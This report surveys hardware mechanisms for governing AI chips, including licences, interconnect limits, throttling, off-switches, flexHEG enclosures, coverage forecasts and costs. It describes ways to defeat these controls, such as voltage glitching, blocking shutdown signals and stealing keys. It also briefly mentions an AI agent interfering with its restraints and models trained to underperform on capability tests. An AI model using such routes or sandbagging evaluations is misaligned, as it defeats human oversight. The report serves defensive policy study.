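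A firmware lock is also open to physical attack. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a common method called voltage glitching. The attacker installs altered firmware and briefly disturbs the power supply at the exact moment the chip checks the firmware's signature. A chip without protection against this can accept the altered firmware. A smuggler would need to repeat the attack on thousands of chips for a large training run, which would be harder to do reliably.

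CNAS notes that some companies already sell hardware with operating licences, much like the product keys that unlock software. According to Ansari, RAND compared its scheme to Intel On Demand, in which a licence unlocks processor features. In RAND's version, a chip with an expired licence would run at 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping.

Other proposals would meter something closer to the activity that worries regulators. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes licences for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Each licence would have an expiry date and a budget, which could be set in arithmetic operations, running time, or uses of outside tools. This would allow finer control, but the hardware would need a trustworthy meter for each type of budget, and the proposal is still conceptual.

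### Limiting how many chips can work together

A time-based licence applies equally to a thousand chips serving separate customers and a thousand chips training one model. Interconnect limits target joint training, which needs fast connections between chips. A chip could communicate at full speed with an approved group, often called a pod, and only slowly with anything outside it.

One version, which Ansari traces to BIS's request for ideas, would limit traffic outside the pod to less than 1 gigabyte (GB) per second. RAND's similar proposal is called the Fixed Set. The chips would need to verify each other's identity, which they could do through attestation, and they would need a communication circuit that enforces the lower speed. Whoever approves a pod's membership could enlarge the pod.

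Suppose two pods train copies of a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and must exchange an update of two bytes per parameter, or 140 GB. Over a single modern network card carrying 100 GB per second, this takes about 1.4 seconds. With a limit of 1 GB per second, it takes about 140 seconds, and the chips may have little to do while they wait. But if the limit applies to each chip separately, 64 chips in a pod could split the transfer and finish in just over two seconds. The effect therefore depends on the size of the pod as well as the speed limit.

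It depends even more on how often the pods have to exchange updates, and researchers are developing training methods that need fewer exchanges. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, at ordinary internet speeds. These models are much smaller than frontier models, but the trend is a problem for a limit that designers would have to set years before a chip goes out of use. He found no quantitative study of what speed limit would block frontier training but still allow legitimate scientific computing, and he rates the chip-level version as speculative.

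In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that could halt large training runs by combining fixed sets, offline licensing and a cap on the total number of operations. But they acknowledge that the mechanisms requiring hardware changes are not ready to deploy. Ansari also quotes their warning that progress in distributed training makes the long-term value of networking limits increasingly questionable.

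### Slowing down AI work

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) addresses the risk that an AI agent with broad access to a computer might interfere with the software meant to restrain it. Shutting down the whole chip would stop the agent, but it would also stop everyone else's work on that chip. The paper proposes controls in the chip's circuits that software cannot reach and that can slow AI work by degrees.

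The controls act on memory, because a GPU's cores do little useful work while they wait for data. Each core has a small, fast store called shared memory, and all the cores use a larger store called the L2 cache, which is faster than main memory. The proposed hardware could reduce the usable size of the L2 cache, delay requests to it, limit how often it responds, or restrict how many sections of shared memory a core can read at once.

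Which control works best depends on whether a language model is reading a prompt or writing an answer. While it reads, it processes many words together and keeps reusing the same data, so a smaller cache slows it down. While it writes, it produces one small piece of text at a time, so the cores are mostly idle when the cache is slow to respond. In the tests, cutting the cache to an eighth of its size slowed reading by 80% and writing by only 3%. Making the cache eight times slower to respond slowed writing by 80% and reading by 3%. The other two controls slowed reading by about two-thirds and writing by less than a fifth. An authority would therefore have to use at least two controls to slow the whole service.

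The hardware changes a setting in one clock cycle, and the chip settles at its new speed within about 5,000 to 80,000 cycles. At the simulated chip's 1.41 billion cycles a second, 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds (the paper gives roughly 50 milliseconds, apparently a unit error). Each control would need at most about 10,000 extra one-bit storage circuits, a tiny addition to a GPU. Ma and Forzani also tried the controls on six other programs, including graphics and scientific calculations. These slowed far less than the language models, except for one grid calculation that also relies heavily on shared memory. Switching off cores, by contrast, slowed nearly every program.

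These slowdowns all come from a simulation of Nvidia's A100, and the tests covered models answering requests, not training. A model running at a fifth of its normal speed can also still give the same answers, only later, and an owner with five times as many chips could make up the difference. Ma and Forzani see the delay as useful because it gives people time to investigate. That makes sense for an agent confined to a fixed set of machines, but much less sense for an owner who can buy more.

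They leave open who or what would trigger the slowdown. A detector on the chip could do it, but that would require better ways to recognise dangerous behaviour from a model's internal workings. An outside authority could instead send a signed command, which the agent or a hostile owner might try to block.

### Off-switches spread through the chip

A smuggler can easily block a shutdown command by keeping the chip off the internet and shielding it from radio signals. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes a deadman's switch, which shuts the chip down unless approval keeps arriving. Thousands of tiny circuits called security blocks would each enforce the licence independently, whereas Petrie's earlier design relied on one piece of firmware.

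Each block controls something small but essential, such as whether a packet of data goes left or right. It has an allowance of operations, which starts at zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number, the owner passes it to the authoriser, and the authoriser returns a licence signed for that number. If the signature is valid, the block increases its allowance, which then falls by one with every operation. When the allowance is zero, the block stops working and the chip's calculations go wrong.

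An attacker normally has to find only one weakness, but to use a stolen chip he would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. A well-timed power disturbance might fool one block, but the attack would have to fool thousands, and the blocks could make their checks at random moments. The blocks also hold no secret to extract, since checking a signature requires only the public key. Petrie mainly wants to stop a covert organisation with perhaps $1 billion from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. He considers resisting a state that attacks the chips openly a more ambitious goal.

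The blocks would take up little space. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. The design work is a larger burden because engineers would have to fit the blocks among the chip's most important circuits, where a faulty block could disable an honest customer's machine. The blocks would have to be built in during manufacture, so an update could not add them to existing chips.

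Nobody can stockpile these licences, because each one must match a fresh random number. But every restart requires new ones. In one of his security calculations, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day. That comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. He suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection would not immediately stop a data centre. Petrie does not report a working chip for either this design or his firmware design.

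### Rules that can change after the chip is sold

Licences and off-switches count something the designers chose in advance, but FlexHEG would let authorised people write new rules later. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early description, required that nobody be able to bypass the check without destroying the device, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without new hardware.

The guarantee processor, sealed in with the accelerator, would check each job against the current rules. Guarantee processors in different devices could also exchange signed messages to add up the computation in a training run spread over thousands of chips.

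Petrie and colleagues suggest, for example, a rule that any model trained with more than a set number of operations must include certain safety features. Another rule could stop training if the model scored too high on a test of dangerous abilities. The second rule would be much harder to enforce, because a developer might deliberately train the model to do badly on the test. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem, and a more secure enclosure would not solve it.

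The guarantee processor would need only a small fraction of the accelerator's computing power. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be able to recheck the work of a single processing unit on a Blackwell chip, which they estimate is about half a percent of the whole chip. But it would also handle all traffic in and out, and Ansari points out that the published work does not include an estimate of how much this would slow the accelerator.

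Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could set the rules. In one arrangement, the guarantee processor would have to install a firmware update about every three months or else block the chip. The updates would fix security holes and keep the rules current, but the people who approve them could also shut the chip down by approving none, which makes the requirement a kind of operating licence. The tamper detector would be separate from the guarantee processor so that no one could destroy a chip remotely.

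The existing flexHEG prototype measures a device's power use at high resolution, which could help show what kind of work the device is doing. Petrie and Aarne present the prototype as an external measuring component, and it is a long way from a processor that inspects jobs and blocks them. Strong enclosures exist for smaller devices. IBM and Private Machines sell four with the highest rating under FIPS-140, a US security standard for cryptographic equipment. No one has publicly broken these four, although someone broke an older IBM device. Engineers would have to adapt such enclosures to the size and heat of an AI accelerator. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, but they expect that early versions may have weaker security and simpler rules, which would fall short of the memo's first requirement.

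### Who holds the keys?

The main objection to all these limits is that they give someone else control over a customer's machines. A government that licensed every exported accelerator could halt another country's data centres by refusing to renew the licences. Ansari considers this objection more political than technical, and thinks many states would find such leverage unacceptable. Letting the chipmaker decide instead would not help much, because Petrie argues that it has a conflict of interest: denying licences could bring it bad publicity. Its servers could, however, distribute the licences that a regulator approves.

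Theft adds to the problem, and the harm depends on which key is stolen. With the licensing key, a thief could sign unlimited licences and free every chip that accepts them, which would defeat the control without stopping anyone's work. He could do more harm in the 2024 design, where a chip accepts only licence numbers higher than the last one it used. If he managed to load a forged licence with the highest possible number, the chip would reject every genuine licence afterwards. The manufacturer's firmware-signing key is more dangerous than the licensing key, because a thief could use it to make malicious firmware look legitimate. If someone destroyed every copy of the licensing key, chips with embedded off-switches would stop for good once their allowances ran out. Keeping backups in several places reduces that risk but makes theft more likely.

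Requiring several parties to sign each licence makes forgery much harder, since stealing one key would not be enough. Petrie mentions a scheme in which two-thirds of the approved regulators would have to sign, and Petrie and colleagues consider requiring a majority of a group of governments.

Requiring several members of a group to sign protects less against a shutdown than against stolen keys, because a chip that needs regular approval stops when approval is missing. If all five members must sign, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing. If three signatures are enough, stopping the chips takes three refusals, but a thief needs only three keys. The chips could instead run until the group agrees to switch them off, but a smuggler could block the command. At thousands of signatures a second, signing would also have to be automatic, with the keys on machines in constant use, where they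 are more exposed than in a vault.

Multiparty control over training runs has been proposed for AI chips, but Ansari found no prototype. Nobody has settled who would choose the signatories or what should happen when one of them does not respond.

Another reply is to let outsiders inspect the design. Petrie and Aarne would publish the guarantee processor's design and its rules, then scan randomly selected chips to check that the factory built what was published. They also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and acting only when two agree, so that a backdoor in one could not control the outcome. Open designs for security processors already exist, including OpenTitan and Caliptra, but an audited guarantee processor controlling an AI accelerator does not. A small separate processor is also easier to inspect than circuits scattered through a proprietary chip, which is a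 disadvantage of the embedded off-switches. An audit could find a secret way to disable a chip, but it would not prevent someone with the legal power to refuse a licence from openly doing so. To limit that power, Petrie and colleagues suggest a list of irrevocably allowed workloads, but a chip would need a reliable way to recognise them.

Finally, a chip could slow down instead of stopping when a licence expires, an option mentioned in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Throttling has the most support from working hardware. GPUs already adjust their clock speed to save power, Intel's product shows that a licence can control what a processor does, and Nvidia's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining was aimed at one type of work. The finer controls for language models have worked only in simulation. But a slower chip is reassuring only if the slowdown is mild. At 1% of normal speed, as in RAND's scheme,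 a one-day job would take more than three months, and most customers would regard that as a shutdown.

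## Does the mechanism have to be in the chip itself?

A safety mechanism does not have to be in the chip. It can be anywhere from the silicon to the walls of the data centre, and the methods that are ready today all operate outside the accelerator. A mechanism close to the calculations can monitor more and is harder to remove. But new circuits take years to introduce and can't be added to chips that customers already own, so a mechanism's location also affects how much of the world's computing power it covers, and how soon.

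### From the silicon to the building

The table draws mostly on Petrie and Aarne. Its last column is a rough judgement because they find it hard to estimate the cost per device of defeating even a good enclosure.

| Position | What it can observe or enforce | Works with existing chips? | Time to introduce | How an owner could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New circuits in the silicon | Instructions, memory and operation counts; can stop the chip | No | 1–4 years to design, then 2.7–3.9 years to displace older chips | Very difficult without damaging the chip |
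| Firmware in the chip | Much the same, within the limits of existing circuits | Yes, if the manufacturer signs it | Months for a simple version | Refuse the update, or defeat the signature check |
| Second chip in the package | Data moving between the accelerator and its memory or neighbours | No | Similar to new silicon | Difficult and delicate |
| Circuit board and enclosure | Power use and data entering or leaving; can disable the accelerator | Partly | Shorter if added after manufacture | Easy for a plug-in card, hard for a sealed enclosure |
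| Network card | Traffic between servers; can block connections | Yes | Shorter than a chip redesign | Swap the card |
| Monitor on the network | Which machines communicate, when and how much | Yes | No chip redesign | Route cables around it |
| Rack or building | Power, heat, and equipment coming and going | Yes | Some equipment is already there | Move the chips elsewhere |

A mechanism built into the silicon can monitor the chip most closely and is the hardest to tamper with. Signals that never leave the chip are difficult to alter. The factory also prints every copy from the same masks, which work like stencils, so nobody can divert some of the chips before the mechanism is added. But a mechanism spread through a secret design is hard to audit, as with the embedded off-switches, and hard to reuse in another company's chip.

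Commodity chips already contain some of the necessary circuits. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processors on each GPU for management tasks, and one of them has full access to the rest of the chip, including its memory. New firmware could give these processors a governance function, although auditors would still have to trust the proprietary chip around them.

Ansari compares three ways to count a chip's operations: the performance counters in today's chips, Petrie's scattered security blocks, and flexHEG's enclosed guarantee processor. He considers the counters the cheapest to adapt but the weakest against a hostile owner. Based on the experience of smartcard and payment terminal makers, he also doubts that Petrie's budget of about 40,000 transistors per security block leaves enough room for protection against physical attack. He suggests using the counters for domestic regulation,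 where operators cooperate, and developing the enclosed design for international agreements.

### A second chip, a board or a network card

Modern accelerators combine several pieces of silicon in one package, so a guarantee processor could be a separate small chip beside the main one. It could also go into the high-bandwidth memory. Today's memory stacks have little or no programmable computing ability, but leading manufacturers are trying to add some. A guarantee processor in the memory could take snapshots of a model during training and recheck a random sample of the accelerator's calculations.

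Memory is itself a commodity part, and a memory design for one accelerator would carry over to others more easily than designs for most other components. A safety feature in memory could therefore reach chips from rival designers without each having to develop its own, though it would still have to wait for a new generation of memory.

The closer a monitor is to the accelerator's cores, the more data it has to handle. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes (GB) a second with its memory, up to 900 GB with neighbouring accelerators, and up to 128 GB over the connection that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate the work needed to encrypt this traffic and check that nobody has altered it, assuming about 75 operations per byte and a chip capable of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second:

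share of computing power = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

Protecting the memory traffic would take computing power equal to about 11% of the accelerator's, compared with about 3% for traffic between neighbouring accelerators and 0.5% for the network connection. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, since dedicated encryption circuits might need less, but they show why a monitor at the edge of the machine is easier to build than one next to the cores.

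A mechanism could replace the module on the circuit board that manages the server. A widely used standard makes this module a plug-in part that operators can change without replacing the main board. The module already has access to information such as power use, but the accelerator's main data does not pass through it, so an owner could more easily feed it false readings.

Another option is to put the mechanism on a card in a spare slot. Each tray in Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 linked accelerators, has eight slots for storage drives, and operators may not need them all. Nvidia lets outside devices read an accelerator's memory directly, but its confidential computing mode, which protects customers from snooping, blocked such reads when Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025. That mode can therefore block an inspector's card from reading the memory, unless the manufacturer makes an exception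 for it.

A card that anyone can pull out needs an enclosure, which could hold one chip, a board, a whole rack or even an entire data centre. Bigger enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit a particular accelerator, but technicians will have to open them more often. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year in the supercomputing study cited earlier, a sealed rack of 72 accelerators has about a 28% chance of needing at least one replacement chip in a given year, compared with 0.45% for a sealed box with one accelerator. That is even before counting the rack's failed cables and pumps.

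Spare accelerators inside the enclosure could take over from failed ones. This is simpler for the NVL72, whose accelerators connect through central switches, than for Google's TPUs, which form a grid that one failed chip can disrupt. The enclosure must also release up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip, through air or liquid channels that don't give an intruder a way in.

Petrie and Aarne consider network cards the most promising place for equipment that engineers can add later. Traffic between servers already passes through them, and modern cards contain programmable processors and encryption circuits. Amazon uses its own cards as a security boundary between cloud customers. It also fits its own cards to NVL72 systems, so replacing the card is commercially realistic. However, accelerators within one server or rack can exchange data over their own faster links, bypassing the card. Large cloud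 companies have also built custom network systems around their cards, and these would be expensive to change.

### Watching from outside

A monitor in a network switch collects less information than a network card that can also read memory. It can record which machines communicate and how much data they exchange, but it can't read the data if the traffic is encrypted. It also detects training only if the training leaves a recognisable pattern in the traffic. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained on machines in several countries that exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. Training this way leaves much less of a pattern to detect.

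Power meters are simpler still, since data centres already measure their consumption. Large training runs draw a lot of power for long periods. Training the language model BLOOM, for example, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts. But a climate simulation can use power in a similar pattern, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would misclassify other work as AI training.

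Combining measurements helps to identify AI training. In one test, a program that used power, network traffic and chip activity did so with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. However, the operators were not trying to fool it, and nobody has systematically tested such programs against users who disguise their work.

All these monitors work only on buildings whose locations are known. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power at 86 sites in September 2026, well above the 15% of chips covered by the earlier count. Infrared imaging can reveal some undeclared sites by their heat, but it can't show whose chips are inside.

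### Adding a mechanism to chips already in use

Retrofitting, or adding a mechanism to equipment after manufacture, is the only way to cover existing chips. Relatively few owners would have to cooperate to cover most of them. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of global AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Fitting new network cards or meters in those companies' data centers could therefore cover more computing power than several years of voluntary adoption elsewhere.

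That would help officials monitor large training runs, but not find smuggled chips.

Software is the quickest retrofit. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are developing software that uses keys in the server's processors to sign a record of the code and data that went into a model. An auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures. But a developer can hide a training run by using other software, so the method can prove what someone did with a machine but doesn't stop them from using it for something else. Petrie and Aarne think this might be enough for domestic regulation, since a company would struggle to hide from its own government a major effort to defeat the system.

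Retrofitted hardware gives more control, but someone has to install it correctly and stop the owner from disconnecting it later. A chip that works only when a particular network card is present would solve part of this problem, but that rule has to be in the chip or its firmware.

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, because data centres built between 2025 and 2030 might still host AI development after 2030. Meeting that target now looks very unlikely, because so little of the design exists.

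### Is it enough to detect tampering?

No known protection is certain to withstand a determined state, so none of the positions in the table would qualify if a mechanism had to be impossible to defeat. Ansari argues for a lower standard, tamper-evidence, under which interference must leave traces an inspector can find. He compares this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which tries to make cheating on nuclear agreements detectable but does not expect to make it impossible.

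His argument depends on who the attacker is. A company trying to avoid reporting requirements or licence fees will mostly look for software flaws, and signed firmware can deal with much of that. A well-funded criminal group might attack some chips physically. A state with specialist laboratories could probably defeat the protection of any one chip, but defeating thousands one by one would be extremely expensive. Ansari therefore thinks a mechanism should make cheating cost more than compliance for companies and criminal groups, and make cheating by states detectable. He worries more about a state sabotaging the design or the factory, since one hidden flaw could affect an entire production run.

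Large training runs need many chips, which helps the inspector. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 accelerators, the owner has tampered with a fraction f of them, and an inspector examines k at random. If the inspector always recognises tampering, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If the owner has altered 500 of 10,000 chips (5%), examining 60 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only ten are altered, the chance falls to about 6%, but ten chips are of little use for training a leading model. Seals and permanent cameras can supply much of the evidence. Petrie and Aarne say that some seals from the Cold War can apparently be broken without detection, but doing that to a large share of the machines in a filmed data centre would be much harder.

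Tamper-evidence works only if an inspector sees the chip, and a smuggler won't present one for inspection. An enclosure could partly solve this by deriving a signing key from tiny electrical irregularities in its own walls. Opening the enclosure would change those irregularities and destroy the key, so the chip could no longer sign a valid attestation. Officials could notice this remotely, but only if they were expecting the chip to report.

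Evidence of tampering also doesn't stop anyone from using the chip. A state that openly leaves a treaty won't care that its rivals can see the broken seals. Petrie and Aarne accept tamper-evidence for verifying what chips have done, but when a guarantee is meant to bind a chip's future use, they want an enclosure that disables the accelerator. Ansari's standard is therefore reasonable for reports and attestations that inspectors can follow up, but too weak for an operating licence meant to hold against an owner who no longer cares about being caught.

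### What could be ready first

Ansari sorts his 20 mechanisms into seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement, then rates each on a four-step scale. Some get more than one rating because a simple version is closer to use than a secure one. Rearranged by position, the main examples look like this:

| Rating | What it means | Outside the chip | Uses functions already in the chip | Needs new or stronger hardware |
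|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, inspections, export controls | None | None |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Customer identity checks, chip registry, limits on cluster size | Timed location checks, commercial attestation | None |
| Requires research and development | Plausible but without a working prototype | None | Proof of how a model was trained | Secure operation counts, flexHEG, off-switches |
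| Speculative | No clear way to build it | None | None | Network limits inside the chip |

Every mechanism rated deployable today works from outside the accelerator. The near-term group includes two that rely on the chip's existing keys and firmware, while almost all those that need new silicon are further from deployment. A government that wants results within two years would therefore have to begin with records, inspections and firmware.

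The ratings measure how ready each mechanism is, not how well it works. Billing records are deployable because cloud companies already keep them, but they don't cover a company that runs its own machines. Ansari assigned the ratings himself, without a panel of experts, and relied on published work, so they may miss more advanced secret projects in companies or governments. He did not assess the mechanisms' costs, which could affect which ones companies are willing to adopt first.

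### How quickly would new chips replace old ones?

Old chips without a feature matter less than old cars or power stations would, because the stock of AI chips is growing so fast. Suppose the world's installed computing power is C today and grows by a factor g each year. After n years it is C × gⁿ, of which C × gⁿ − C is new. If a share s of the new computing power carries the feature, then

coverage = s × (C × gⁿ − C) ÷ (C × gⁿ) = s(1 − g⁻ⁿ)

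If the stock doubles every ten months, g is about 2.3. With the feature in every new chip (s = 1), coverage is about 56% after one year, 81% after two and 92% after three. If only 70% of new computing power has the feature, coverage reaches about 40%, 57% and 64%, and can never exceed 70%.

The latest figures are slightly higher. On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In the formula, g is the growth of the whole stock, which can differ from the growth of additions. In 2025 the stock tripled while new installations grew 2.7-fold, according to an earlier Epoch AI analysis. But if additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at about the same rate, because the newest chips soon make up most of the total. So 2.5 is a reasonable value for g. Epoch AI's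 *AI chips* lists a similar figure for 18 November, 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity over a year.

| Share of new computing power with the feature | g | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.3 | 56% | 81% | 92% | 100% |
| 100% | 2.5 | 60% | 84% | 94% | 100% |
| 100%, if growth slows sharply | 1.5 | 33% | 56% | 70% | 100% |
| 70% | 2.5 | 42% | 59% | 66% | 70% |
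| 5% | 2.5 | 3% | 4.2% | 4.7% | 5% |

Within the range of Epoch AI's estimates, the growth rate has little effect on coverage after three years. An older estimate from Epoch's chip data, 3.3-fold annual growth since 2022, would raise it only from 94% to 97%. A real slowdown would have a much larger effect. Epoch sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may just reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive in volume.

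These years count from the first shipment, so they exclude the time needed to design the chip. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to add the feature to all leading designs, so reaching 84% coverage would take three to six years from the start of work. This roughly matches their own estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years until chips with the feature displace the others in frontier development.

The formula also assumes that the share s is constant from the first day, but a new chip takes time to replace its predecessor in production. Epoch estimates that the H100 and its close variants supplied about 8% of the new computing power from Nvidia's A100 and H100 families in the third quarter of 2022, then 42%, 70% and 87% in the next three quarters. With a similar start, coverage would reach each level several months later than the formula implies.

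The model leaves out chips that wear out or go into storage. Older chips retire first, so counting retirements would raise coverage. Epoch AI also leaves retirements out of *AI Chip Sales* and expects their effect on the total to be small. The data have other limitations: they include some delivered chips that are not yet running, omit smaller chip designers, and give computing power as the theoretical maximum speed.

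Retrofitting is missing as well, but it is easy to add. If an update reaches a share u of the existing stock on the first day, coverage becomes

coverage = s(1 − g⁻ⁿ) + u × g⁻ⁿ

With s = 0.7 and g = 2.5, an update that reaches half of today's chips brings coverage to 50% at the start and 62% after one year, compared with 42% after one year without the update. After three years, coverage is 69% with the update and 66% without it. Retrofitting therefore matters most if the danger is close. For an agreement that takes effect in five years, putting the feature in more new chips helps far more.

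Even when a high percentage of new computing power has the feature, a large amount can also remain uncovered. At g = 2.5, the stock after three years is 15.6 times today's. If 70% of new computing power has the feature, the stock without it will be more than five times today's entire stock. Even if every new chip has the feature, today's 20.2 million frontier chips remain uncovered until they retire. One percent of them is about 200,000 chips, twice as many as in the earlier example of a leading training run. These older chips will become less competitive as new chips improve, but a rule against models above a fixed size would still have to account for them.

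Coverage in this model means only that the feature is present. If operators switch it on in half of the chips that have it, 94% coverage becomes 47%, and unchecked chips reduce the useful figure further. The share s could also fall over time if buyers moved to rival chipmakers that don't include the feature.

A dedicated line of safety chips with 5% of sales can never cover more than 5% of the stock, however fast the market grows, so it can't monitor AI development in general. It could still serve a narrower purpose if certain buyers were legally required to use it. Suppose the buyers who need export licences account for 5% of new computing power, and every licence requires the safety version. Then s is 100% for the new chips these buyers receive legally. If their stock grows at the same rate as everyone else's, its coverage follows the top rows of the table. Smuggled ordinary chips would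 still lack the mechanism.

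## Who gains and who pays when a chip carries these features?

Buyers gain from features that show a chip is genuine, keep their data private or help them run a data centre. Location reports, operating licences and off-switches mainly benefit governments and the public, while buyers bear the inconvenience and risk. The extra silicon and software cost little compared with the price of an accelerator. A chipmaker could lose far more if customers stop trusting its products, but it could also gain if verification leads a government to allow sales it would otherwise block.

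| Feature | What the buyer gets | Who else benefits | What the buyer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Proof that the chip is genuine and its firmware unaltered | Regulators who need reliable evidence | Dependence on the maker's keys |
| Confidential computing | Protection for data and model weights | Governments worried about stolen models | Some loss of speed |
| Fleet monitoring | Warnings about faults and idle chips | The maker, which sees how its chips perform | Operating data leaves the building |
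| Location report | An inventory, and evidence of where data is held | Export-control officials | An investigation after a false alarm |
| Operating licence or off-switch | Perhaps permission to import the chip at all | Regulators and treaty partners | A shutdown |

### What buyers want for themselves

Chip buyers have long worried about counterfeit and tampered parts. Infineon, a German chipmaker, puts a secret key in its chips at the factory. According to Semiconductor Engineering, the customer can use the key to confirm where a chip came from and to check its memory for anything that should not be there. This is close to the attestation a regulator would want, but Infineon provides it to protect the customer.

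CNAS reports that leading AI developers have also expressed a need for better physical security and confidential computing, mainly to protect their models and algorithms. Some companies use hardware security to train a model jointly without showing each other their code or data. CNAS argues that research into these protections would also help governance, because thieves seeking model weights and smugglers evading controls may attack chips in similar ways.

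A treaty inspector would need a lock that also restricts the AI company using the chip, and that company has no commercial reason to pay for one.

Buyers also have an interest in fleet monitoring, but it is hard to tell from the price how much they value it. Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026 at no cost, as Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports. Giving it away can make commercial sense if it makes Nvidia's chips easier to run. The tool covers 100,000 or more GPUs, which operators presumably enrolled voluntarily, because Nvidia gave that figure in the same announcement that made the tool compulsory for some customers, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. So there was some demand for a free tool, though it reached only a small part of the market.

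Even location checks have a commercial use. According to Semiconductor Engineering, companies already use timed signals for data sovereignty, meaning rules or promises about which country data stays in. A cloud company could use such a check to show a German bank that its records are on machines in Germany.

The same measurement becomes less welcome when someone else receives it. Maarten Bron of the test-equipment company Keysight told Semiconductor Engineering that people give Instagram access to their location without thinking, but worry when they read that a government, a bank or an insurer is using location services. An operator that sees on its own dashboard that an accelerator is missing can look for it, but if a government notices first, the operator may face an investigation, even if the chip is only in a repair shop.

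Lost speed can cost a buyer more than the security circuits cost the maker. If confidential computing slows a job by 5%, the buyer needs about 5% more chips to finish on time, or roughly $2,000 extra for every $40,000 accelerator. A company protecting a valuable model might pay that, but a university running weather simulations on public data would probably switch the feature off, even though the circuits are already in its chips.

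### What the features cost

The maker has four kinds of cost. Design cost covers the engineers who develop and test the feature, and the maker pays it once, however many chips it sells. Silicon cost covers the extra material and chip area in every chip. Support cost covers updates, landmark servers and staff after the sale. Lost sales cost the maker the profit on chips that customers would have bought if the feature had been left out.

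The form of a mechanism matters, as Infineon found when it studied adding location tracking in 2020. The plan involved isolated secure rooms at a subcontractor for the final programming and testing. Erik Wood, a senior director at Infineon, told Semiconductor Engineering that this would have turned a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one. The rooms and machines were expensive to rent, and Infineon would have had to guarantee a minimum quantity and keep the capacity fully used. It chose to rely on the security already in its chips, which customers can use if they care about it.

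The 150% increase is a poor guide to costs for AI accelerators, because $3 would be less than 0.01% of the price of a $40,000 chip. But the price rose because special handling and fixed costs are expensive when spread over few units, and that also applies to accelerators.

Suppose a maker sells a million accelerators a year at $40,000 each. Each chip costs $10,000 to make and earns $30,000 in gross profit, a margin of 75%. The maker spends $50 million designing a safety feature. The feature takes up 0.5% of the chip, the upper limit Petrie calculated for his embedded off-switches, and adds at most $50 to the manufacturing cost. Location checks for five years cost $63.5 million, the top of the range derived earlier from Avellar and Grunewald's estimate. The maker can put the feature in all of one year's chips or only in a special version that makes up 5% of sales.

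| Cost per chip | All 1 million chips | 50,000 special chips |
|---|---|---|
| Design | $50 | $1,000 |
| Silicon | $50 | $50 |
| Five years of location checks | $64 | $1,270 |
| Total | $164 | $2,320 |
| Share of the $40,000 price | 0.4% | 5.8% |

The special version costs 14 times as much per chip because fewer buyers share the fixed costs. It might need fewer landmarks, which would narrow the gap, but the number of landmarks depends more on how many regions the network covers than on how many chips it checks. Customers who can choose will also compare the special version with an ordinary chip that is cheaper and has fewer restrictions. This economic argument for putting a mechanism in commodity chips holds even if nobody is trying to cheat.

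A small loss of sales could easily exceed these costs. If a feature adds a cost to every chip, the maker loses the same amount of profit when the following share of its customers goes elsewhere:

equivalent share of lost sales = extra cost per chip ÷ (price × gross margin)

If a chip sells for $40,000 at a 75% margin, adding $100 to its cost reduces profit as much as losing about 0.33% of sales (100 ÷ (40,000 × 0.75)). On a million chips, the feature costs $100 million, which is the profit on about 3,300 chips. If distrust drove away 5% of buyers, the maker would lose $1.5 billion, the equivalent of adding $1,500 to the cost of every chip.

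The assumed price in this example is plausible. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* cites an estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 advanced AI chips worth $5–7 billion into China in 2024, which implies $36,000 to $50,000 each. If the margin were 50% instead of 75%, the equivalent share of lost sales would rise from 0.33% to 0.5%.

Buyers can make a similar calculation about an off-switch. A buyer who sees a 1% chance that a political dispute will permanently disable a new $40,000 chip should count an expected loss of $400, which is more than all the costs in the first column of the table. A bank or hospital whose services depend on the chip would lose more than the purchase price. A location check carries much less of this risk, as long as a failed check doesn't trigger anything automatically.

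If chips are scarce, a maker loses no sales when one customer leaves, because another buys the chips. Distrust would then cost the maker money only once supply caught up with demand. The maker would still care during the shortage, since a large customer that has rewritten its software for a rival's chips may not come back.

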